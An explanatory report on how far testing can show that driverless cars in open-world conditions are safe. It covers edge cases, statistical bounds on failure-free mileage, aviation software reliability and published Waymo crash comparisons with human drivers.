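# The long tail of unseen scenarios and the limits of testing open-world autonomous systems

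## What is being claimed when a system is said to be tested enough

An autonomous system is a machine that operates without a human at the controls, such as a driverless taxi, a delivery robot or a drone that plans its own route. Before it goes into service, somebody has to argue that its developers have tested it enough. For conventional software, developers can use measures such as the share of code lines or logical branches that the tests ran. There is no equally simple measure for a car that drives itself through a city, because what can go wrong depends on the street as much as on the code.

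Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares two street scenes. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on the post of a stop sign fixed in the ground. The car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they want to, and drive on. In the other, a road worker holds a pole with a stop sign on it, and the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Any respectable training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but the right behaviour depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground. Other clues may help, such as a high-visibility jacket, visible roadworks, a pole resting on the road surface, or a detailed map of permanent signs. But the roadworks may be round the corner, and the map may contain errors or not exist for that street.

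### The terms

Both scenes belong to an open world, an operating environment that changes over time and whose possible situations nobody can list in advance. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) warns engineers against assuming that they have fully characterised the environment or that it will stay the same. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade and colleagues at Bosch, 2019) stresses that new features and interactions can appear suddenly after a product's release. For example, if a city introduces a new kind of hand-held sign next spring, a car that passed its tests this autumn will not have been tested on it.

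Developers limit the situations a system has to handle by stating an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions for which they designed it, such as city streets, dry weather and speeds up to 50 km/h. But both stop-sign scenes fit that description. If the developers exclude roadworks, the car still has to detect them, and the only clue in sight may be the sign that it misreads. Koopman and Widen point out that a car with no driver on board has to keep itself within its ODD, and has to respond acceptably when a downpour that wasn't forecast pushes it outside.

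Within the ODD, testers describe possible courses of events as scenarios. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) sets out several levels of detail for these descriptions. A logical scenario gives ranges, such as a car approaching a stop sign at 20 to 50 km/h while a person stands within a metre of the post. A concrete scenario fixes every parameter, for instance 38 km/h, 0.4 metres and an overcast sky. If nobody thought to include an important parameter, such as whether the post is fixed, a tester can run ten thousand concrete scenarios from those ranges without ever varying it.

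The ODD defines which situations the car may meet, and the operational profile gives their frequency in real use as a probability distribution. In a hypothetical example, of every 10,000 encounters with stop signs, 9,900 involve a fixed sign that nobody is touching, 90 involve a fixed sign with a hand on the post, and 10 involve a sign held by a worker.

The failure rate is the expected number of failures of a stated severity per mile, hour or scenario. Severity needs stating because some assessors count crashes, and others near misses or human takeovers. For failures per scenario, Zhao and colleagues write the rate as a weighted sum over kinds of scenario:

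θ = Σ θᵢ · Opᵢ

Here Opᵢ is the share of operation that falls into kind i, and θᵢ is the probability that the car fails in a scenario of that kind. Suppose the car fails at one in a million fixed signs, whether or not someone has a hand on the post, and at half of hand-held signs. Then θ is about 0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.5, or roughly 0.0005, which is one failure in 2,000 encounters. Nearly all of these failures come from hand-held signs, which make up 0.1% of encounters.

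Coverage is the share of a defined set of situations that the tests have exercised. *SCOUT* (2025), a paper on tools for measuring coverage, describes it as the degree to which a dataset includes all possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the ODD. In an open world that total is unknown, so in practice people measure against a set they have written down. Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 26 publications and found that 12 measured against requirements, 8 against scenarios and 6 against the situations a vehicle might face. The meaning of a full score depends on the set chosen. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) gives the example of overtaking an over-wide vehicle, which a tester working through the requirements has no reason to try if no requirement mentions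 it. Similarly, a team can reach 100% on a list of stop-sign scenarios in which every sign stands on a fixed post, without testing any other kind of stop sign.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after testing and fixing. Engineers usually define risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so the residual risk at the street corner depends on how many hand-held signs the car still misreads and on what happens to the worker when it does.

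### Kinds of edge case

Engineers call such awkward situations edge cases. The term is misleading because it suggests that these situations are rare and that rare situations hardly matter. Koopman instead defines an edge case as anything the training data under-represent or lack, regardless of how often people see it.

Some edge cases are rare objects. Koopman has seen stop signs at naval air stations that tell road traffic to yield to crossing jet fighters. Ed Olson, chief executive of the autonomous-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. Other rare events may look ordinary, as when spilled oil or sand makes a dry road slippery. Koopman uses a lottery to explain why such events are missing from the data. Powerball offers a million-dollar prize and a grand prize with odds of about 1 in 292 million, but someone who studies a million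 tickets to learn the payoffs will probably see no million-dollar winner and almost certainly no grand-prize winner.

The worker's stop sign is a rare combination of common things. More pictures of people, poles and signs do not help by themselves, because none of the three was missing. School crossings produce similar combinations. A hand-held stop paddle means "stay stopped" when the guard extends it and nothing when it hangs at the guard's side, and a student may have a stop sign printed on a T-shirt.

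Developers can also miss common things that happened to be absent where they collected their data. Koopman's team found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. People disagree about whether to call such things edge cases. Tech Brew reports that school buses, which have given Waymo's robotaxis difficulty, are too common to qualify, but under Koopman's definition they qualify whenever the training data contain too few of them.

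For a tester, the practical difference is how soon driving on real streets reveals the problem. Yellow raincoats will appear in the first wet week, but a rare object or event may not appear during the whole test programme. Combinations are also very hard to list, because thirty yes-or-no features of a street scene allow about a billion of them. Koopman also argues that the many rare kinds together carry a risk too large to ignore. Whether they do depends on how their frequencies fall off.

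### Three claims

A developer who says a system has been tested enough may be making any of three claims, and good evidence for one may not support another at all.

The coverage claim is that the developers have tested every relevant kind of situation, so it is false if they have missed even one. For the claim to be true at the street corner, their tests must include the hand-held sign, the printed T-shirt and whatever else might appear there.

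The rate claim is that failures of a stated severity happen less often than some figure, averaged over real use. It can be true while the coverage claim is false. If hand-held signs turned up once in a billion encounters, a car that failed at every one of them would have almost the same overall failure rate as a car that failed at none. Conversely, a car may pass one test on every kind of stop sign and still fail at one ordinary stop sign in a thousand, because a single test of each kind will rarely expose a fault that infrequent.

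The acceptability claim is that people should tolerate the remaining risk, which cannot be established by counting alone. ISO 26262, a standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk that is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts. Koopman and Widen argue that a good average safety record is not enough to meet this definition. They imagine automation that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. The road worker could face a similar increase in risk if a car that was safer than human drivers on average concentrated its failures on workers who hold signs. Some rules apply regardless of average safety. A recall in the United States covered a driving system that its developers had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. Koopman and Widen think such a system would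 probably count as an unreasonable risk even if rolling stops reduced rear-end collisions.

Regulators have begun to ask explicitly for the acceptability claim. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, with support from the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and Britain. An official of the forum expects them to enter into force in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Manufacturers must demonstrate that their system poses "no unreasonable risk" (UN News, 2026). The standard is a competent and careful human driver, according to a law firm's summary, Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation, a co-chair of the drafting group explains that the rules rely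 less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on monitoring in service and on a safety case, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This gives manufacturers considerable freedom to choose which coverage and rate claims to base the argument on.

### A rate without a list

An open world is close to fatal for the coverage claim, since nobody can tick off a list that nobody can write. The rate claim does not need the list. A pollster can estimate a party's share of the vote without knowing the reasons people have for voting, and an assessor can likewise draw scenarios at random from real operation and count the failures. If a car with failure rate θ goes through t independent scenarios and fails in k of them, the probability of that particular record is

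θᵏ(1 − θ)ᵗ⁻ᵏ

This expression includes the number of trials and the number of failures, but not the number of kinds of situation. Hand-held stop signs appear in the sample at the rate they occur on the street, whether or not anyone has thought of them.

Zhao and colleagues treat test miles as a sequence of concrete scenarios drawn from the operational profile. In their hypothetical example, 500 scenarios on the road yield 17 near misses. The estimated rate is 3.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.8% to 5.0% under the usual normal approximation. This estimate can be calculated without sorting the scenarios into kinds, but for the same reason it doesn't show what to repair.

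Three conditions have to hold before anyone can rely on such a claim, and the first is enough exposure. Five hundred scenarios are enough to measure the rate of near misses if it is a few percent, but a sample of that size will almost surely contain no fatal crash, and estimating the rate of fatal crashes takes a very large number of miles. Exposure here means trials that are more or less independent, so a car that passes the same worker at the same junction 200 times in an afternoon gains little more exposure than it would from passing once.

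The exposure has to be representative, with the same mix of situations as the use to which the claim applies. A fleet that avoids roadworks during testing samples a different mix from the one its passengers will encounter. Poddey and colleagues regard this as a basic obstacle in open worlds, because judging whether a sample is representative requires knowing which features matter, and that depends on the system's design. Metal structures may matter a great deal to a car with radar, for example, while heat radiation may not matter at all to a car without a sensor for it. The objection applies most strongly to test sets assembled by hand. Random sampling from actual service largely avoids it, because the sampling procedure produces the match without needing a list of features. Before launch, however, there is no service to sample, and afterwards the sample covers only the places and seasons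 in which the fleet has driven.

Finally, the system and the world have to stay the same between testing and the use of the results. Zhao and colleagues note that the failure rate may not stay constant when software is updated or the environment changes, though they allow that a constant rate can be a useful approximation. Bennett Jones reports that the new UN rules bar vehicles from relying on a system that modifies itself by learning in real time. This removes one source of change, but ordinary updates can still alter the system.

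A claim that respects these conditions can be very narrow. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider an on-board monitor that allows or blocks the car's planned manoeuvre. Their hypothetical log holds 50,000 of its decisions, all from one slice of operation, such as city streets by day in dry weather, at junctions with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with software version 5.2. The monitor intervened needlessly twice and missed a danger twice. Even within this slice, they consider the decisions approximately independent at best, because successive decisions on one journey affect each other. They also show that if the log doesn't record the types of the four failures, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

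### The strong thesis and the moderate one

Researchers disagree about how far these problems undermine the claim that a system has been tested enough. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, the computer scientist Sifakis (2026) takes the strong view that neither probability nor testing can currently establish coverage. He argues that autonomous vehicles face an enormous, if not infinite, number of scenarios and that there are no criteria for choosing among them, so random testing cannot give sufficient evidence even with a very large number of simulated miles. Tests of neural networks can reveal defects but cannot prove their absence. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, had already rejected the number of miles driven as a sufficient measure of testing.

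Sifakis also rules out testing only the hardest situations and inferring that the car can manage the easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems (2025)* checked that assumption on eight openly available autopilots, and it failed for five. A car that obeys the worker's sign in heavy traffic might still drive past it on an empty road.

On the moderate view, each kind of testing supports limited claims under stated assumptions. Salako and Muhammad hold that operational data can give strong statistical support to claims about reliability if the data are detailed enough and the model fits them. Poddey and colleagues, who stand between the camps, call the plan to prove safety by driving a set number of miles "fundamentally intractable" when it is the whole argument, but they give statistics an important place beside simulation, design analysis and observation after release.

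The two sides are partly discussing different claims. The vast number of possible scenarios undermines a claim that testing has covered them, but it does not by itself invalidate a failure rate estimated from real operation. Sifakis's objection to simulated miles applies to estimated rates too, because it concerns whether the test miles are representative. A developer who cites simulated miles has to explain how they correspond to real ones. The harder disagreement is over whether anyone can meet the conditions for estimating failure rates as low as those required for safety. For safety-critical tasks, Sifakis puts the required rate at around one failure in 100 million hours of operation.

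## How much failure-free operation a low failure rate requires

Sifakis's figure for safety-critical tasks, one failure in 100 million hours, is too low to measure in a test programme of ordinary length. The length needed depends partly on how often the system fails during testing. It is shortest when the system never fails, so the failure-free case gives a minimum.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a car has the same probability p of a fatal crash in every mile, and what happens in one mile has no effect on any other. It completes one mile without a fatal crash with probability 1 − p, two miles with probability (1 − p)², and n miles with probability

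(1 − p)ⁿ

An assessor who has seen n clean miles can use this expression to reject high values of p, because a car with a high p would probably have crashed by then. The usual convention is to reject any value that gives the clean record a probability below 5%. The highest value that survives satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and taking logarithms gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the formula reduces to

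n ≈ 3/p

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million miles, the car therefore has to drive about 3 million miles without a fatal crash. A car with a true rate of one per million miles or worse would pass this test at most 5% of the time. The probability that a car which passes is safe enough is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what share of the cars tested are too dangerous.

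Higher confidence requires relatively little extra distance. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) puts the multiplier at 2.99 for a 5% chance of error and 9.21 for a 0.01% chance. Reducing the chance of error by a factor of 500 therefore takes only about three times the distance, whereas reducing the target failure rate by the same factor takes 500 times the distance. For Sifakis's figure, 95% confidence takes 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years for a single car driving continuously.

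A car that is safer than the target can still fail this test by chance. Under the same assumptions, a car with half the target rate has a 22% chance of finishing without a fatal crash, and one with a tenth of the target rate has a 74% chance. Testers can decide in advance to allow one fatal crash, but the required distance then rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p.

### Matching and beating human drivers

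Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, applied the bound to road deaths. In 2013 crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Setting p to that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph cover about 22 million miles a year, so they would need 12.5 years. (Waymo's cars have since driven about 271 million miles, according to a report linked by Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), but *Data*, an Arizona news report, mentions a death in a crash involving one of them.)

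If people do die during the test, the assessor has to estimate the rate from the number of deaths, which takes much longer. Estimating it to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 96 deaths, because the number of deaths varies by chance with a standard deviation roughly equal to the square root of the expected number. For 96 expected deaths, the standard deviation is about 10, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard deviations, or 20%, to either side. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, which the hundred cars would need 400 years to drive.

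Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers is even harder if the improvement is modest. Suppose the cars' true death rate is 20% below the human one. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the cars about 43. A count of 43 is just low enough to establish the difference with 95% confidence, but the actual count will exceed 43 by chance about half the time. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an 80% chance of detecting the improvement requires 11 billion miles of driving. The required distance grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles. Their formula gives about 1.1 billion miles for cars that halve the death rate, though it is only approximate with so few deaths.

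Kalra and Paddock's results for three kinds of outcome, with the time that the hundred cars would need, are as follows.

| What the miles have to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no failures, that the rate is at most the human rate | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
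| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| A 20% improvement on human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

These figures are optimistic because they are calculated as if the human rate were known exactly. One year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying rate, which fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The human rate also includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile. Leaving them out would lower the benchmark and raise the required distance. A regulator could reduce the distance by asking only for evidence that the cars are not much worse than human drivers, an option Kalra and Paddock mention.

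Other papers set targets stricter than the human rate. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) starts from a human rate slightly higher than RAND's, aims for half of it and adds a safety factor of two, which gives 844 million failure-free miles. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* sets its target between a twentieth and a thousandth of the human rate, partly because the total allowed rate must also cover dangers other than perception errors. With RAND's death rate, that would take between 5.5 and 275 billion failure-free miles. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) gives a requirement of 30 billion miles for a rate of one fatal error in a billion hours, assuming a speed of 30 mph. A car with that rate would average one failure over that distance, so showing the rate with 95% confidence would take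 about 90 billion failure-free miles.

### Life-testing flight software

Aviation engineers faced this problem earlier, with much lower target rates. The best-known requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it seems. A system that just meets it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

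Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper of 1993, worked out what it would take to test software to such a level. Flight-control software typically reads its inputs and computes a response ten or more times a second. If each input has probability p of triggering a failure, and the software handles K inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

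1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ ≈ 1 − e⁻ᴷᵖᵗ

The approximation is very close when p is small, so an analyst can treat failures as arriving at a constant rate of Kp per hour. Butler and Finelli take a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission. That is a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, so the average wait for the first failure is 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Running copies side by side divides the wait by the number of copies, but with 10,000 copies it is still 114 years. They add that fault-tolerant systems are usually too expensive to run more than ten copies.

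One failure is also very little evidence. Butler and Finelli show that if testers stop at the first failure, and set the pass mark so that they reject a good system only 5% of the time, they will accept a system ten times worse more than half the time. Waiting for three failures reduces both error rates to a few percent, but requires running the same 10,000 copies for 342 years. That is 3 × 10¹⁰ hours in total, the same as the zero-failure bound requires.

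Testing faster than real time can help if the software rarely receives inputs in service. If it receives one a day and testers can run one every tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected wait for the first failure falls to 1.3 years. Flight-control software already receives an input every tenth of a second, so testing at that speed saves no time. Computers have since become much faster and cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at the debate, Littlewood and Strigini accept that very extensive simulated testing has become feasible, but note that the doubt then concerns the test equipment, including the program that judges whether each output was correct.

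### What a clean record predicts

The zero-failure bound puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but someone about to board the aircraft may want to know how long the aircraft will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) answer this question with Bayesian statistics, which represents an observer's beliefs about the unknown rate λ as probabilities and revises them with new evidence.

They begin with an observer who knows nothing about the system and gives every value of λ equal weight. A system with rate λ runs for t₀ hours without failing with probability e⁻ᵏ, where k = λt₀. After seeing t₀ clean hours, the observer multiplies the weight on each rate by this probability, which reduces the weight on high rates most. Rescaling the weights so that they add up to one gives t₀ · exp(−λt₀). The probability of surviving a further t hours is the average of exp(−λt) over these weights:

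P(survive t more hours) = ∫ exp(−λt) · t₀ exp(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After 1,000 failure-free hours, this observer has even odds of seeing another 1,000 and can be 95% sure of only about the next 53. To have even odds of a billion hours without a failure, the observer must first see a billion failure-free hours.

Giving equal weight to every failure rate, however high, puts far too much weight on very unreliable systems, and Littlewood and Strigini concede that this starting point is unrealistic. They therefore also consider observers with definite prior beliefs. Suppose a system is required to have a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, and it has run for 1,000 hours without failing. In one of their examples, an observer who concludes that the system meets the requirement must have given it a 45.8% chance of surviving that long before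 the test began. In another, the figure is 49.9%, so in both cases the test added very little to the observer's confidence.

A short test cannot distinguish between low failure rates. A system that fails once in a million hours on average has a 99.9% chance of running for 1,000 hours without failure, and one that fails once in 100,000 hours has a 99.0% chance. Passing a 1,000-hour test therefore hardly favours the lower rate. A pass is strong evidence against a rate of one failure every 100 hours, though, because a system with that rate would have less than one chance in 20,000 of passing. An observer who finishes the test confident that the rate is one in a million hours rather than one in 100,000 must have other grounds for that confidence.

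Confidence in a system's reliability might also come from the developer's methods, but a short record of successes is weak evidence. If a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems out of ten, an observer who began with no opinion about the method should expect it to succeed next time with probability 11/12. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) argues that the calculation should include evidence about the design, such as the verification of a simple safety monitor, alongside the road tests. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to include this evidence without overstating prior belief.

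Littlewood and Strigini argue that engineers might achieve an extremely low failure rate and not know it until the product had been in service for a very long time. The limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the claim, the confidence required and the evidence available for the particular system. Littlewood and Strigini have corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit.

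### Independence, a constant rate and representative miles

The arithmetic is sound, but critics doubt that it describes real software. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) imagine a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs and gives a wrong answer when the counter passes 65,535. It works 65,535 times and is then certain to fail on the next run. Ladkin (2022) replies in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that these runs are not independent trials, because each one leaves the counter higher for the next. Clearing the memory before every run would remove the dependence.

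Some real systems come close to this ideal. *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022) gives the example of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. A year may pass between demands, so the outcomes are plausibly independent. The requirement for the software protection system at Britain's Sizewell B reactor was no more than one failure per 1,000 demands, partly because there were other protections behind it, and statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that the system met this requirement. By the zero-failure bound, demonstrating this rate at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 demands without a failure. A car operates without such pauses and carries its estimates of its position and of surrounding traffic from one moment to the next, so an error can persist.

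Adding together the hours of many copies also requires independence. Another of Daniels and Tudor's examples is a program that fails on 29 February. One copy started on 1 March 2016 would run for 35,040 hours before failing. The zero-failure bound for that record is about one failure in 11,700 hours, which holds because the program fails only once in four years, though it doesn't show that the software is correct. If 10,000 copies instead ran for one year without a leap day, they would log 87.6 million failure-free hours. The bound would then be about one failure in 29 million hours, which understates the program's true failure rate by a factor of more than 800. The copies share the same calendar, so they provide far fewer independent trials than the same number of hours from independent programs would. A fleet of cars running the same software in the same city has a similar weakness when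 the first snow falls.

The bound on the average failure rate holds even if some miles are more dangerous than others, because if the average risk per mile over the test is p, the probability of n miles without a failure is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. Applying the result to later driving, however, requires the assumption that the rate stays the same. *Certified Control* (2021) says that any change to the code invalidates the mileage behind it, and *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* likewise holds that testing must start again. Under that rule, RAND's hundred cars would cover only about 1.8 million miles per version if they received new software every month. A month without a death would then show only that the death rate was below about 160 per 100 million miles, which is about 150 times the human rate. Discarding all the earlier miles is probably too strict for a small change,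 but keeping them requires an argument, based on something other than the mileage, that the change did no harm. Reliability growth models are meant to make use of the record while developers are still fixing faults.

Testers must start again after a failure only if the developers then change the software, although Daniels and Tudor also say that they must do so after any failure. If the software stays the same, testers can include the failure in the calculation, using a formula that Kalra and Paddock give.

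The estimated failure rate can be far off if the test miles do not match the mix of conditions in service. Suppose snow accounts for 1% of the miles in service, but the cars are never tested in it. If they cause one death per million miles in snow, that adds one death per 100 million miles to the overall rate, about as many as human drivers cause in all conditions. Driving 275 million miles on dry roads without a death would not reveal this risk. Human supervision can also make test miles unrepresentative. If a safety driver takes over to prevent a crash, a clean record reflects the performance of the car and driver together, unless engineers work out what the car would have done alone.

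### Why minor crashes do not settle the question

The required distance is inversely proportional to how often the outcome occurs. In Kalra and Paddock's table, showing that a vehicle matches the human rate of reported crashes takes 1.6 million failure-free miles, compared with 275 million for deaths. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) reports similar calculations by Smith at 99% confidence, with 725,000 miles for all crashes and 300 million for fatal ones. A developer can realistically collect enough miles to draw some conclusions about ordinary crashes.

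The same crash-free record also limits the rate of fatal crashes, but only very loosely. After 1.6 million miles without a crash, the upper bound is 190 crashes per 100 million miles, and the record does not rule out that all of them would be fatal. That would be about 170 times the human death rate. Lowering the bound to the human death rate requires assuming that the car's crashes are, on average, no more deadly than those of human drivers.

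The proportion of crashes that are fatal varies even among human drivers. Since the required distance is inversely proportional to the rate, Smith's distances imply that about one in 400 crashes is fatal across all vehicles. For heavy trucks, *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* gives required distances of 2.6 million miles for crashes and 241 million for fatal crashes, which implies about one in 90. Trucks crash much less often per mile than other vehicles but have more fatal crashes per mile, so anyone comparing only crash rates would conclude that trucks are safer.

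For an automated car the proportion is harder to guess, because its serious failures may have different causes from its minor ones. A car that keeps its distance and parks well will have few scrapes, but it may still misread a road worker's hand-held sign and drive into the roadworks at full speed. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) observes that the rarest events often matter most in deciding whether to release a vehicle, and that they leave its safety uncertain even after millions of miles.

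## What the records of deployed fleets show, and whether they carry over

Driverless cars have now covered almost the 275 million miles that RAND asked for. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance, gives a total of 170.7 million through the end of 2025, excluding Atlanta. Outside Atlanta, the fleet drove about 92 million miles in the next six months.

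Waymo's ride volume has grown quickly. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, used a figure of 50,000 paid rides a week at about five miles each, and at that rate 300 million miles would take more than 20 years. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September 2026.

### Comparing the fleet with human drivers

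A fleet's crash rate means little without a human rate for the same streets, but fleet operators report crashes more fully than human drivers do. American operators have to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and until 2025 they had to include trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Human drivers leave about half of all their crashes and a third of their injury crashes unreported, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an article by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Comparing raw counts would therefore be unfair to driverless cars.

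Waymo compares its fleet with human drivers on outcomes that both sets of crash records capture fairly well, such as injuries and airbag deployments. Its researchers take human crashes from police records and mileage from state traffic data. They include only passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where the fleet operates, and give more weight to the districts where it drives most. They also raise the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police.

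Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits somebody else's car every 100 miles is as crash-prone as these drivers, but it would look twice as bad if compared with their rate of one crash per 200 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both its own fleet and human drivers.

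*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study for Waymo, applied this method to 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 96% fewer injury crashes (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer airbag deployments (76% to 98%). No type was significantly more frequent than among human drivers. The table below gives the overall results from Waymo's update to 271.3 million miles, and the crash counts in the last column can be calculated from those results.

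| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Waymo's crashes, and the number expected of human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 183, against 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 80, against 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 3, against 58 |

Chance cannot plausibly explain any of these differences. The smallest count is three crashes, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, which means a reduction of 85% to 99% if the benchmark is right. Three may be too low, because Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and classes a crash as unknown until the report arrives. With five more crashes, the reduction would still be 86%. Without the allowance for unreported injuries, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

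The benefit varies by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the benchmark's 404, and 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with 169. They had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with an expected 13, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Other American operators publish much less. Tesla announced in December 2026 that its robotaxis had passed 10 million miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not make clear whether the total includes supervised driving or tests before paid service began. Even if every mile had been driverless and nobody had been seriously injured, 10 million miles would be too few to show that the fleet is no worse than human drivers on serious injuries. With Waymo's benchmark of 0.21 per million miles, the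 zero-failure bound requires about 14 million miles.

### Checks from outside the company

In *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS preprint, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) handled the reporting problem differently. They read the operators' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. At least two of the three had to agree on each answer, and the answer was yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes.

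By this standard Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The ratio is 0.32, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40. Results for individual crash types are much less certain. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, which is 91% below the human rate. They were also hit from behind 40% less often, but the interval for that ratio, 0.35 to 1.03, just includes 1, which would mean no difference. Crashes with cyclists were 19% more frequent than among human drivers, but that estimate is based on three crashes and has an interval of 0.38 to 3.69. In Waymo's later and larger count, crashes that injured cyclists were 86% below the human rate.

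This check is only partly independent, because Waymo supplies the mileage and the operators write the crash descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify such descriptions and found that it adopted the operators' framing. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way.

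Insurance claims are a separate source of evidence. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo covered about 25 million miles. Waymo reports that its cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims in the study than human drivers in general. The figures were 86% and 90% when compared with drivers of recent-model cars. This second comparison partly addresses Koopman's point that a new car like Waymo's is much safer than the average American car, which is about 12 years old.

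Robotaxis also often drive empty, with no occupants who could be injured in a crash. Hubbard puts the share of robotaxi miles driven without a passenger in California at nearly half. In Jang's analysis of crashes from all operators, someone was injured in 28% of the driverless cars' crashes, compared with 66% of the human drivers'. The driverless share rises to 44% when the robotaxi had people in it, so by this estimate empty vehicles account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity.

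That figure describes how severe crashes are, while most of Waymo's advantage comes from having fewer of them. If Waymo's rate of injury crashes rose in the same proportion as Jang's share does, from 28% to 44%, it would be about 1.0 per million miles, still more than 70% below the benchmark. Waymo also says that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that the reduction in airbag deployments is about as large as the reduction in injuries.

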